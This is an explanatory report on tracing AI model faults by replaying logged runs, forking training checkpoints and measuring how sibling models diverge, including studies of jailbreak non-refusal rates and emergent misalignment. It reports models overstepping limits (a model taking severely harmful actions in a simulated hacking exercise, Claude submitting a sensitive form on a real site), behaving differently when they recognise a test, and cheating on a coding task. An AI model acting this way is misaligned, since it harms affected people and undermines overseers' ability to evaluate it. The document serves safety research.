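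Outside systems may also have changed, and repeating an action on them could do further harm. The incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were less severe, but in some of them Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and an exact rerun could submit it again.

Rare faults take many reruns to study. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 runs, a developer needs about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Starting reruns from a saved point closer to the fault makes it more common, but the measured rate then applies only to conversations that have already reached that point.

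Finally, the model may notice that it is in a replay. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking exercise, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In every harmful run, its reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake, so we can't infer from this result how often the model would do the same to a system it considered real. Recognising a test could also make a model behave better than usual. One check is to replay a random sample of ordinary logged conversations through the same set-up. If the copy behaves differently from the deployed model in those conversations, the replay itself may be affecting the results.

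## How far training runs diverge after they branch

To trace a fault to a part of training, a developer forks an earlier checkpoint and trains it again. But any two continuations will differ somewhat, because training amplifies chance differences such as the order of the examples. A developer who suspects that a dataset caused drift therefore needs to know how far the runs would have diverged even if both had used the same data.

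### Forking a training run

To run the forked-run experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, in which continuations of one checkpoint differ in a single factor, the developer has to copy more than the weights. Training a language model reduces its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Most language-model training uses a variant of Adam, an algorithm that sets each step from running averages of earlier gradients, which measure how the loss responds to each weight. Two copies with the same weights but different running averages will therefore take different next steps.

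Suppose the developer of the hypothetical assistant forks the last checkpoint that lacked the citation fault. One copy is trained on the original data and ends with a fault rate of 8%. Another is trained without a suspect set of documents and ends at 3%. Removing documents also changes the order and grouping of the remaining data, so the developer trains a third copy on all the documents in a new random order. If the third copy ends at 4%, most of the drop from 8% to 3% could be random variation in training.

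Some of this variation remains even when every setting is the same. Chang and colleagues found that pretraining runs with the same seed, code and settings began to differ at the first step and could end with weights pointing in largely different directions.

### Measuring the separation

The simplest measure is the distance between the two sets of weights, usually divided by the size of one of them:

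‖θ_A − θ_B‖ / ‖θ_A‖

A developer can calculate the distance between two checkpoints' weights without running any prompts, but it can be misleading, because swapping two of a network's internal units, along with all their connections, changes many weights and leaves every output the same.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares outputs instead. If model A gives each possible next token x the probability p(x), and model B gives it q(x), then

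D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

Suppose the only possible tokens are "yes" and "no". If A gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and B gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037

in units called nats. Swapping A and B gives 0.044, so the order matters. Researchers usually average the result over many tokens of text.

A smaller divergence does not always mean fewer changed answers. If A gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and B gives it 0.49, the KL divergence is only 0.0008, but the two models prefer different answers. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with the originals. The share of tokens on which the top choice changed was close to the average total variation per token (half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)|),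 with a median ratio of 1.05 between the two. KL was a worse guide because the share of changed choices grew roughly with its square root, so a KL four times smaller meant only about half as many changes. The conversion factor also varied fourfold between models and texts. Felicio altered these copies after training, so the figures may not apply to forks.

The third measure, the loss barrier, tests the models that lie between A and B. Averaging the two sets of weights in different proportions gives a straight line of new models, and the barrier is the largest amount by which their loss exceeds the corresponding average of the two original losses:

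barrier = max over α from 0 to 1 of [ L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B) ]

If both models have a loss of 2.0 and the worst mixture has a loss of 2.6, the barrier is 0.6. When the barrier is close to zero, researchers call the models linearly connected and say they lie in the same basin, a region of weights with low loss throughout.

### Early forks and late forks

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that when a training run is forked largely determines whether the two resulting image classifiers end in the same basin. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training them with different data orders and random alterations to the images. When they forked at the start, the worst mixture of the finished copies' weights was no better than random guessing, except in the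 smallest network. Copies forked later ended in the same basin, starting from about 3% of the way through training for ResNet-20, a small classifier, and from 20% for the larger ResNet-50.

Copies that fork later also have less training time in which to separate. To check whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of two networks for a full-length run after the fork, regardless of when they forked. The barriers were the same, so the result depended on the state of the network at the fork rather than the remaining training time.

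The copies in that experiment saw different data throughout, which kept pushing them apart. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this influence by training both copies on the same examples in the same order. They changed one copy's weights once, at a chosen moment, and kept everything else identical. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to put two copies of ResNet-20 in different basins. After only 0.5% of training, the same kinds of change had much less effect. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, produced a barrier between the copies.

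Kwok and colleagues also relabelled one copy's internal units to match the other's as closely as possible. This did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions rather than the same function with its units arranged differently. A better matching method might still lower them.

### Forks of pretrained models

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, and forks made at that stage are usually much more stable. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint generally stay in its basin, while independently trained models do not. The type of fine-tuning also matters. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured barriers between models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters,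 which add a small set of weights and leave the original ones fixed. The barriers grew with longer training but stayed below 0.35, even between heavily overfitted models.

More pretraining does not always make a model more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of MultiBERT, a family of older language models, taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining produced the largest barriers. They also found that longer pretraining could make OLMo, an open model, less stable when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. They suggest that the models had fitted their pretraining text too closely, but did not test this. A developer therefore needs to measure the variation between seeds from a late checkpoint rather than assume it is stable.

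### Divergence over pretraining

The difference between pretraining runs with different seeds changes in four phases rather than growing steadily. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found this in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, where they compared five seeds at each of five sizes of the open Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million weights. They measured the difference as the KL divergence between seeds, averaged over 4,662 tokens of text.

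Until about step 16, the models gave nearly equal probability to every token, and the divergence between them barely changed. From step 16 to 256 they became much more alike as they learned how common each token is. From step 256 to 2,000 they diverged sharply, because they had begun to use context and did so in different ways. After that they slowly became more alike again. Larger models did this faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The loss fell throughout, so the models were getting better at predicting real text even as they diverged.

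Runs with different seeds made the most similar predictions on common tokens and on function words such as "the". On rare tokens, their predictions were further apart at the end of training than at the start. An invented citation consists largely of rare names and titles, so siblings' predictions may differ more on it than their average divergence suggests. Fehlauer and colleagues used only English text, and warn that the gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training may have affected the early phases.

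Pythia's seeds shared no training at all. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much a shared history reduces disagreement. They forked small character-level models at four points and trained the copies on the same remaining data in different orders. To measure disagreement, they combined the copies' predictions and averaged the KL divergence from the combined prediction to each copy's own. Compared with models trained separately from the start, the share of disagreement lost was approximately

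0.857 (b/T)^0.445

where b is the amount of training before the fork and T is the total. A fork halfway through loses about 63% of the disagreement, so the siblings keep 37%. The formula cannot hold to the very end, because copies forked at b = T are identical and should lose all of it, not 86%. The latest fork tested was at 62.5% of training. LoRA adapters trained from that point disagreed another two to four times less than copies with all their weights retrained.

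### Tiny changes in the middle of pretraining

In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a design like that of Kwok and colleagues to test language models partway through pretraining. They ran 364 pairs of continuations, using a model with 76.8 million weights and OLMo-2 1B, which has about 1.5 billion. They changed either the weights or Adam's running averages, typically by one part in 100,000, and then trained both copies on the same examples.

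When they changed the small model's weights by this amount at step 2,000 of 5,000, its top prediction differed on 35.7% of tokens after 200 more steps. The average loss hardly moved. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, 28 of 200 answers changed while accuracy stayed at 56.0%. The same change at step 4,000 altered none of the 200 answers. The difference between the two fork points persisted after 1,000 steps:

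| Measure after 1,000 steps | Small model, forked at step 2,000 | Small model, forked at step 4,000 | OLMo-2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens with a different top prediction | About 27% | 1–1.5% | 2.3% |
| Generated texts that stayed identical | 0% | 75% | 64% |
| Benchmark answers that changed | 13% | 1% | 0.45–1.25% |

The large effect in the first column came from a checkpoint chosen because it was highly sensitive. Liu and colleagues trained OLMo-2 further after it had finished pretraining, so its smaller effect is consistent with pretrained networks being more stable. However, the two models also differ in size and data.

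Changing the data made the copies diverge more than any of the tiny changes did. In a further test of the 1.5-billion-weight model, using a different training algorithm, copies trained on different data had different top predictions on 8.7% of tokens, compared with at most 1.9% after any of the tiny changes.

Liu and colleagues also propose a sensitivity score that estimates, without running two continuations, how strongly training at a checkpoint would amplify a tiny change. Across ten checkpoints, the score had a correlation of 0.64 with how different the copies' training steps became, but the learning rate alone had a correlation of 0.98. The learning rate was falling by the second half of the run, which may explain much of the contrast between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

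A separate test used 90 new pairs of continuations from three seeds, holding out one seed at a time. Adding the score to simple measures, including the learning rate, reduced the error in predicting token disagreement by 6.3% but increased the error in predicting early growth in the separation by 4.1%. With only three seeds, neither result is reliable. A developer choosing where to fork should look at the learning rate first.

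### Why similar models give different answers

A model computes a score for every possible next token and turns these scores into probabilities. As Liu and colleagues explain, the top token cannot change if every score moves by less than half the gap between the top two. A shift of 0.1 can therefore reverse the choice when the gap is 0.1, but not when it is 4. The reversal barely affects the loss, because both tokens already had nearly the same probability. Improvements on some prompts can also cancel declines on others, as happened on PIQA.

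Small differences between models grow as they write, because each token becomes part of the text they continue. If two models had a 1% chance of choosing different tokens at each step, independent of earlier steps, about 47% of their 64-token answers would differ somewhere.

A small distance between two models' weights doesn't guarantee that they behave alike either, because changes in some directions affect a model's answers far more than changes in others. Kwok and colleagues found that weight distance was strongly related to barrier height (the rise in loss along the straight line between two models' weights) in image classifiers, but found little or no relationship in fine-tuned language models.

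Even a behaviour averaged over many prompts can depend on the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five fine-tuning runs for each combination of base model and dataset, with only the seed changed. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase depended partly on the seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the five runs.

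### Do connected models share mechanisms?

A barrier between a deployed model and an earlier checkpoint may mean that they reach their answers in different ways. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) count two models as using similar mechanisms if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. They conjecture that if a barrier remains between two trained models after relabelling their units, their mechanisms differ.

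To test this conjecture, Lubana and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures containing a small box whose position revealed the correct label, then fine-tuned them on pictures without the box. At low and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned model usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box when it was present. At a high learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two models, and the fine-tuned model no longer relied on the box. These experiments support the conjecture, but the researchers prove it only for a simple network on simplified data.

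*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in language models. The paper compared copies of BERT, an early language model, that were fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies fell into two groups with barriers between them, an exception to the rule that fine-tuned models share a basin. One group tended to accept any second sentence made from the same words, so it could conclude from "the dog scared the cat" that the cat scared the dog. The other was more sensitive to sentence structure. The models performed similarly on the standard test, so a developer could easily have missed the difference that the barriers pointed to.

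The absence of a barrier is much weaker evidence. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that connected models can use different mechanisms, and give linear models as an example. Suppose a model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁, x₂ and y are always equal in the training data. The weights (1, 0) use only the first input and the weights (0, 1) use only the second, but both fit the data perfectly. So does every mixture of the two, which makes the barrier zero. If a user supplies x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 0. To find this difference, a developer has to test inputs that separate the two cues, as Lubana and colleagues did when they moved the box to the wrong position.

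## How well one checkpoint predicts another's behaviour

Because weights alone do not reveal which prompts two models will answer differently, researchers have compared related models' answers one prompt at a time.

### 150 models with known relationships

Chang and colleagues measured how prediction weakens as models become less closely related. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models that covers 25 data recipes, each a different way of choosing and filtering pretraining text. For every recipe, they took three models pretrained on 100 billion tokens with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each of these 75 models twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models of about a billion weights each.

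Chang and colleagues gave all 150 models the same 3,212 prompts, each a harmful request worded to get past a model's safeguards. They sampled 20 responses to each prompt from each model, and a separate model judged which were refusals. A model's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its 20 responses that were not refusals.

Even two exact copies would not have identical measured rates, because 20 responses give only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. This noise lowers the correlation between models, so Chang and colleagues corrected for it:

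corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_a ρ_b)

Here r is the measured correlation between models a and b, and ρ_a and ρ_b are their reliabilities. A model's reliability is the expected correlation between its rates and a fresh set of rates from the same model. To estimate it, the team split the 20 responses into two sets of ten, calculated the correlation h between the two sets of rates, and converted h to the value for 20 responses with the formula 2h/(1 + h).

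If h is 0.90 for one model and 0.82 for the other, their reliabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, and the square root of the product is 0.92. Dividing a measured correlation of 0.80 by 0.92 gives a corrected correlation of 0.87.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Prompts that reliably break one model and also reliably break the other | Second model's non-refusal rate on the first model's weakest tenth of prompts, relative to the first |
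|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run, data and fine-tuning examples | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Data and fine-tuning examples | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Fine-tuning examples only | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 data recipes. The particular pretraining run therefore affects which prompts break a model much more than the data does.

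Rerunning pretraining with the same seed and data is no substitute for keeping the checkpoint. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, code and data. After fine-tuning, models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with each other. For the same data recipe, the average correlation was 0.985 between models that shared a pretraining run and 0.814 between models pretrained with different seeds. Runs that shared only their initial weights, or only their data order, were no more alike than runs that shared neither.

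Some of the agreement between any two models comes from prompts that are easy or hard for all models. Chang and colleagues could estimate this part for 1,212 of the prompts, each pairing one of 300 requests with one of 91 templates (reusable wordings). When they subtracted the average effects of each template and each request, leaving only what was specific to the combination, the advantage of sharing a pretraining run rose from 0.210 to 0.525. A correlation of about 0.8 between models from separate runs therefore overstates how far they share particular weaknesses.

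### How much a high correlation leaves uncertain

Correlation does not directly give the size of a forecast's error. Suppose the true non-refusal rates vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 30 points. The best straight-line forecast from a related model then has a typical error of

30 × √(1 − 0.984²) ≈ 5 points

if the two share a pretraining run, and about 18 points if the correlation is 0.811. Even a perfect forecast of the rate would leave a single response to chance, as with reruns of an exact copy.

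The third column of the table uses a stricter test, in which Chang and colleagues counted a prompt as reliably breaking a model if the model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten. Prompts that reliably broke one model also reliably broke its closest sibling only 75.0% of the time. Much of the shortfall is probably sampling noise around the cut-off. If a prompt's true non-refusal rate is exactly 90%, even an exact copy has only a 68% chance of reaching 18 non-refusals out of 20. The last column supports this, because on average the closest sibling was almost as vulnerable to these prompts as the first model.

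The ranking of attack templates is much more consistent between close siblings than between separate runs. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 2.2% of the time on its closest sibling and 25.3% of the time on a model from another run on the same data. The best template is less stable, remaining the best in 67% of comparisons between close siblings and 27% between runs.

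The data recipe matters more for how often a model fails overall. It accounted for 49% of the variance in average non-refusal rates, the pretraining run within a recipe for 32%, and the fine-tuning seed for 19%. The ranges around these shares are wide, running from 12% to 70% for the data recipe. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked the recipes differently from their six-model averages in 23.4% of cases.

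The refusal judge also made errors. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, but a check of its labels suggested about 27.8%. If it made the same mistakes on the closest siblings' similar responses, they would have looked more alike than they were. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models themselves. Close siblings were still more alike, but the difference in correlation was 0.156, compared with 0.203 using the judge's labels for the same responses.

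### Identifying a pretraining run from its answers

A fine-tuned model's pattern of failures is distinctive enough to identify its base model. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs as a reference, and matched each remaining model to the reference with the most similar non-refusal rates. They found the right run all 75 times. With only 50 random prompts, they were right 98% of the time. Identifying the data recipe of a model from an unseen run was much harder, and they succeeded for 24 of 50 models, using all but one of the prompts.

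An outsider who suspects that a provider has changed its base model could try a similar test if the old model's answers are on record. But the test has worked only when the reference model and the model being identified differed solely in their fine-tuning seed. A commercial update usually changes the fine-tuning data too, which could alter the pattern of answers enough to make an unchanged base model look new.

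The correlation of 0.984 also comes from siblings whose fine-tuning differed only in the order of the examples, and siblings with different data will probably predict each other less well. All 150 models came from one collection of base models and one fine-tuning recipe. Replacing the safety data used in fine-tuning, which was tested for one of the data recipes, left the advantage of a shared run almost unchanged (0.178, compared with 0.175). The advantage was slightly larger in models with 150 and 300 million weights, at 0.204 and 0.211, but nobody has repeated the comparison at the size of a commercial model.

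Reasoning accuracy, like harmfulness, can depend on the fine-tuning seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, with the same data and settings but different seeds, which set the order of the examples and the initial weights of the LoRA adapter. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question reasoning test. The second model scored lower partly because of logic questions and partly because 41% of its answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. All three still reasoned almost entirely in Greek. A developer could have used any one of them to predict the others' reasoning language, but not their accuracy.

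### Predicting what further training will improve

Siblings can also help forecast a change. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, tested this with 18 fine-tuned versions of two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Most were public checkpoints that different groups had trained with reinforcement learning. For each version, Duan measured how much the success rate had risen on competition mathematics problems that the original model solved occasionally, but in no more than about 10% of attempts.

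A forecast can fail because it is poor or because the outcome is mostly chance. To separate the two, Duan estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any forecast could be expected to reach with the average gain across runs. The method splits the runs into two halves and correlates their average gains. If that correlation is 0.68, the formula that Chang and colleagues used gives the reliability of the full average:

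R = (2 × 0.68) / (1 + 0.68) = 0.81

The ceiling is √R = 0.90. Duan's actual ceilings for independently trained runs were 0.89 and 0.90, so in principle it is highly predictable which problems improve on average. The ceiling was also 0.89 for both ancestors on problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions.

The pattern of gains depends more on the ancestor than on the problems. On 152 problems that both ancestors solved at least once but no more than half the time, the average gains of one ancestor's descendants had a correlation of only 0.25 with those of the other's. The two ancestors share a pretraining run, because DeepSeek trained its model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but the gains still differed after DeepSeek's additional stage of training. Part of the difference may come from the test, because Duan allowed the descendants of DeepSeek's model to write answers up to about ten times as long.

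Duan then measured how much of the predictable part a developer could forecast without looking at any sibling. If a signal has a correlation of ρ with the average gain, it captures a share ρ²/R of the variance that is predictable at all. For DeepSeek's model, the best signal was the success rate of a larger model from the same family, with a correlation of 0.52. On the problems used for this comparison the ceiling was 0.95, so the share is

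0.52² / 0.95² = 0.27 / 0.90 = 0.30

For the Qwen model, a correlation of 0.45 and a ceiling of 0.91 give 0.24. The ancestor's own success rate was a much weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.29. Combining all the signals did not improve the predictions.

A single existing sibling gave better predictions. Duan held out each run in turn and predicted its gains from one separately trained checkpoint with the same ancestor. The table gives the average correlations. Each target was a single run, which is harder to predict than an average.

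| Predictor of a new run's gains | DeepSeek model | Qwen model | DeepSeek model, separate baselines | Qwen model, separate baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One existing sibling | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Best signal from the ancestor | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Larger model's success rate | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The last two columns correct a bias in the first two. Each gain is a success rate after training minus an estimate of the ancestor's rate. If that estimate is too low for a problem, every sibling's gain on that problem is too high, which makes the siblings look more alike. Duan removed this effect by using different samples of the ancestor's answers for the two sides of the comparison. The sibling was still the better predictor, but by a smaller margin.

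The ceiling for the average is about 0.9, but one sibling predicts another much less accurately. The pattern shared by independent runs explained 28% of the variance in a single run's gains for DeepSeek's model and 36% for Qwen's. Sampling noise explained another 5% and 7%, and the rest was particular to the run. Averaging several siblings removes some of this variation. For DeepSeek's model, the correlation rose from 0.54 with one sibling to 0.62 with two and 0.66 with four, although some of these siblings were closely related.

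Duan's results also show that a forecast can look better than it is if it predicts final accuracy rather than the change in accuracy, which is what matters for diagnosing drift. The signals available before training captured 54% and 58% of the predictable variance in final accuracy, about twice the share they captured for gains, because a model tends to remain good at what it was already good at. These results come from mathematics problems and two models with 1.5 billion weights, so they don't show whether siblings develop the same unwanted behaviour.

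### Siblings that match now but diverge later

Two siblings can do equally well on the same tests and still respond differently to the next round of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an OLMo-2 1B checkpoint taken after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. They then gave all six copies the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models to refuse harmful requests.

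After this stage, the web and safety copies were within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The team then ran the same DPO training on both, using data about general helpfulness. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task, which both copies learned equally well, lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1.

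The order of the data was decisive. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro trained two more copies on both safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. The table shows how many points each copy's refusal rate on three sets of harmful prompts then fell during DPO.

| Last text before fine-tuning | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

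A developer who wants to test an update on a sibling before applying it to the deployed model therefore needs to compare their training histories as well as their current behaviour. The difference may be small in practice, because it depended on the size of the last batch of data relative to everything before it. When 500 million tokens equalled about 1% of earlier training, the safety copy kept 9.1 points more of its refusals. At 0.1% the advantage was 3.0 points, within the variation between seeds, and at 0.01% it was about 0.5 points. But many developers end pretraining with a specialised stage larger than 1%, such as Olmo 3's, which was about 1.7% of the pretraining before it.

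The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier measured at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The last data changed how firmly the habit of refusing persisted, with little sign that it made the model safer.

### Predicting which answers an update will break

An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still make it fail questions it used to answer correctly. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for ways to predict these regressions in five updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the new versions failed 25% to 29% of the questions that the old versions had answered correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share ranged from 2.6% to 23.6%.

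Sheng and Lu scored each signal by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen regression above a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. One signal, the old model's confidence in its answer, is available before anyone runs the new model. It was useful on MMLU-Pro, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84, but close to guessing on HumanEval, a programming test, where it scored 0.44 to 0.64.

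The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and usually for simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, it often helped to add the difference between the probabilities the two models assigned to the same written answer, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied between updates. Combining several comparisons of the two models rarely beat the best single comparison.

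On MMLU-Pro, a measure of how far the two models' answer probabilities differed scored 0.94 to 1.00 at detecting regressions when the test included only questions that the old model had answered correctly. Any change of answer on those questions was a regression. When the test included all questions, the score fell to between 0.67 and 0.77, because the measure also picks up answers that the update corrected. With the same change, the score for the new model's confidence fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. The lower figures are the realistic ones for deployment, where a developer usually doesn't know which of the old answers were right.

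Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In the best of three cases, this fixed 29% of the regressions and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, the cross-version signal fixed 27% and 31% of the regressions but did not raise accuracy, because the old model introduced as many errors as it fixed, or slightly more. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer should expect smaller improvements.

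These findings are consistent with Duan's work, which also found signals from the ancestor weak and got better forecasts from the results of other runs. Sheng and Lu compared successive releases rather than sibling runs. In at least two of their pairs, the internal layers had different sizes, so the developer could not simply have continued training the old weights. They also took only one answer per question from each model, always choosing the most probable token, so some of the regressions may be near-ties that a tiny change could reverse.

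### Forecasts from the ancestor's weights

If no sibling exists yet, a developer can try to forecast the effect of new training data from the ancestor alone. Researchers have tested this mostly on unwanted side effects, including emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, made forecasts from the very first training step. For each of 75 groups of test prompts, Nadaf defined a margin M, the log-probability that the model gives to a harmful answer minus the log-probability it gives to a harmless one. Starting from the ancestor's weights, the expected change in the margin after one small step is

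ΔM ≈ η ⟨∇M, u⟩

where u is the direction in which the training data first pushes the weights, η is the size of the step, and ∇M measures how the margin responds to each weight. The angle brackets mean that the corresponding entries are multiplied and the results added up. If the sum is positive, the step makes the harmful answer relatively more likely.

For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this calculation's forecasts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the margins had moved, even after 375 steps, mostly because it identified prompts whose margins move easily under any training. Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material for a security course, a framing that usually causes much less misalignment. The forecasts for the two datasets correlated at 0.99 across prompts, and the difference between them was only about 7% of what they had in common. The first step on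 ordinary chat data pushed the margins towards harmful answers more directly than the first step on insecure code did.

The forecast also did not hold for the models' written answers. After fine-tuning, the insecure-code models gave answers that a judge rated as misaligned 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the models trained on the teaching version. A developer could use this method to choose which prompts to watch during training, but it has not been shown to identify a dangerous dataset. It has been tested on only one model, fine-tuned with LoRA adapters.

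A second experiment by Nadaf gives stronger evidence that the ancestor matters. Nadaf recorded the directions in which the ancestor's activations moved when a system prompt described the speaker as reckless instead of cautious, while the text of the answer stayed the same. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5%. The misalignment therefore seems to depend on something the model could represent before fine-tuning. But with the reckless-speaker directions blocked, the model also no longer gave the bad advice it was trained on, so the blocking may have removed its ability to play any bad character.

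*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that the ancestor's activations on the test prompts alone could predict how aligned the model's answers would be after narrow fine-tuning. This was true of both the base model and the instruction-tuned model made from it.

*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes its forecast by imitating the effect of training without changing any weights. The method runs the ancestor on the new training examples and averages its activations at each example's last token. It then multiplies this average by a chosen strength, α, and adds the result to the ancestor's activations while the ancestor answers test questions. These answers are the forecast.

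Wang and colleagues tried this on datasets that seemed unrelated to a particular animal, place or politician but could change how often a model named it as its favourite. Neither a keyword search nor inspection by GPT-4o revealed the problem. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Favourite | Named before training | Named after training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
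| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two forecasts were close, the third greatly underestimated the change, and the last got its direction wrong. Even the close ones are weaker evidence than they appear, because Wang and colleagues tried several values of α and reported the best result, whereas a developer would have to choose α without knowing the true rate. For one set of harmless instructions, the true rate of unsafe answers after training was 44.9%, while the forecast was 46.9% at α = 1, 52.1% at α = 2 and 1.1% at α = 3.

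The method's main advantage is speed. For Qwen3-14B, a forecast took about 450 seconds on one GPU, compared with about 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning. When fine-tuning takes less than three-quarters of an hour, training a sibling and testing it is better. A forecast would save more time on a long training run, but nobody has yet shown that the method works on one.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compares several ways of predicting failures from training data. One method gives the forecaster the results of fine-tuning weaker models on the same data. Using the forecasts to edit real fine-tuning data before training often reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether this improved the model's actual behaviour.

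## Retraining branches to find the stage that caused a trait

An accurate forecast of a change doesn't necessarily identify its cause. To find the cause, a developer can fork the training run and change one ingredient of the later training, either a whole stage, such as reinforcement learning, or part of one, such as the answers in the fine-tuning data. If the trait disappears, the original ingredient was necessary for it in that training sequence. If the trait survives, the rest of the training was enough to produce it.

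### Leaving out Gemini's later training

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) tested whole stages this way. The company's interpretability team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the Gemini data mixture. The team then compared these siblings with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

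The tests measured how the models acted in dilemmas about alignment, how often they suspected they were being tested, and how they handled requests that were harmful or only looked harmful. A coding task measured how often the models cheated when asked to make a program run faster. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised user prompts and had another model grade their reasoning and answers.

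The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly throughout. The team concluded that most safety-relevant properties in Gemini seem to come from pretraining and SFT together. The team warned against extending this claim to other model families and said it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

The comparison shows that Gemini's later training was not needed to produce these properties. It does not separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT, as one reader commented on the post. Another reader suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak, in which case a stronger version could have changed the result. The error bars cover only variation in the test results, not between training seeds.

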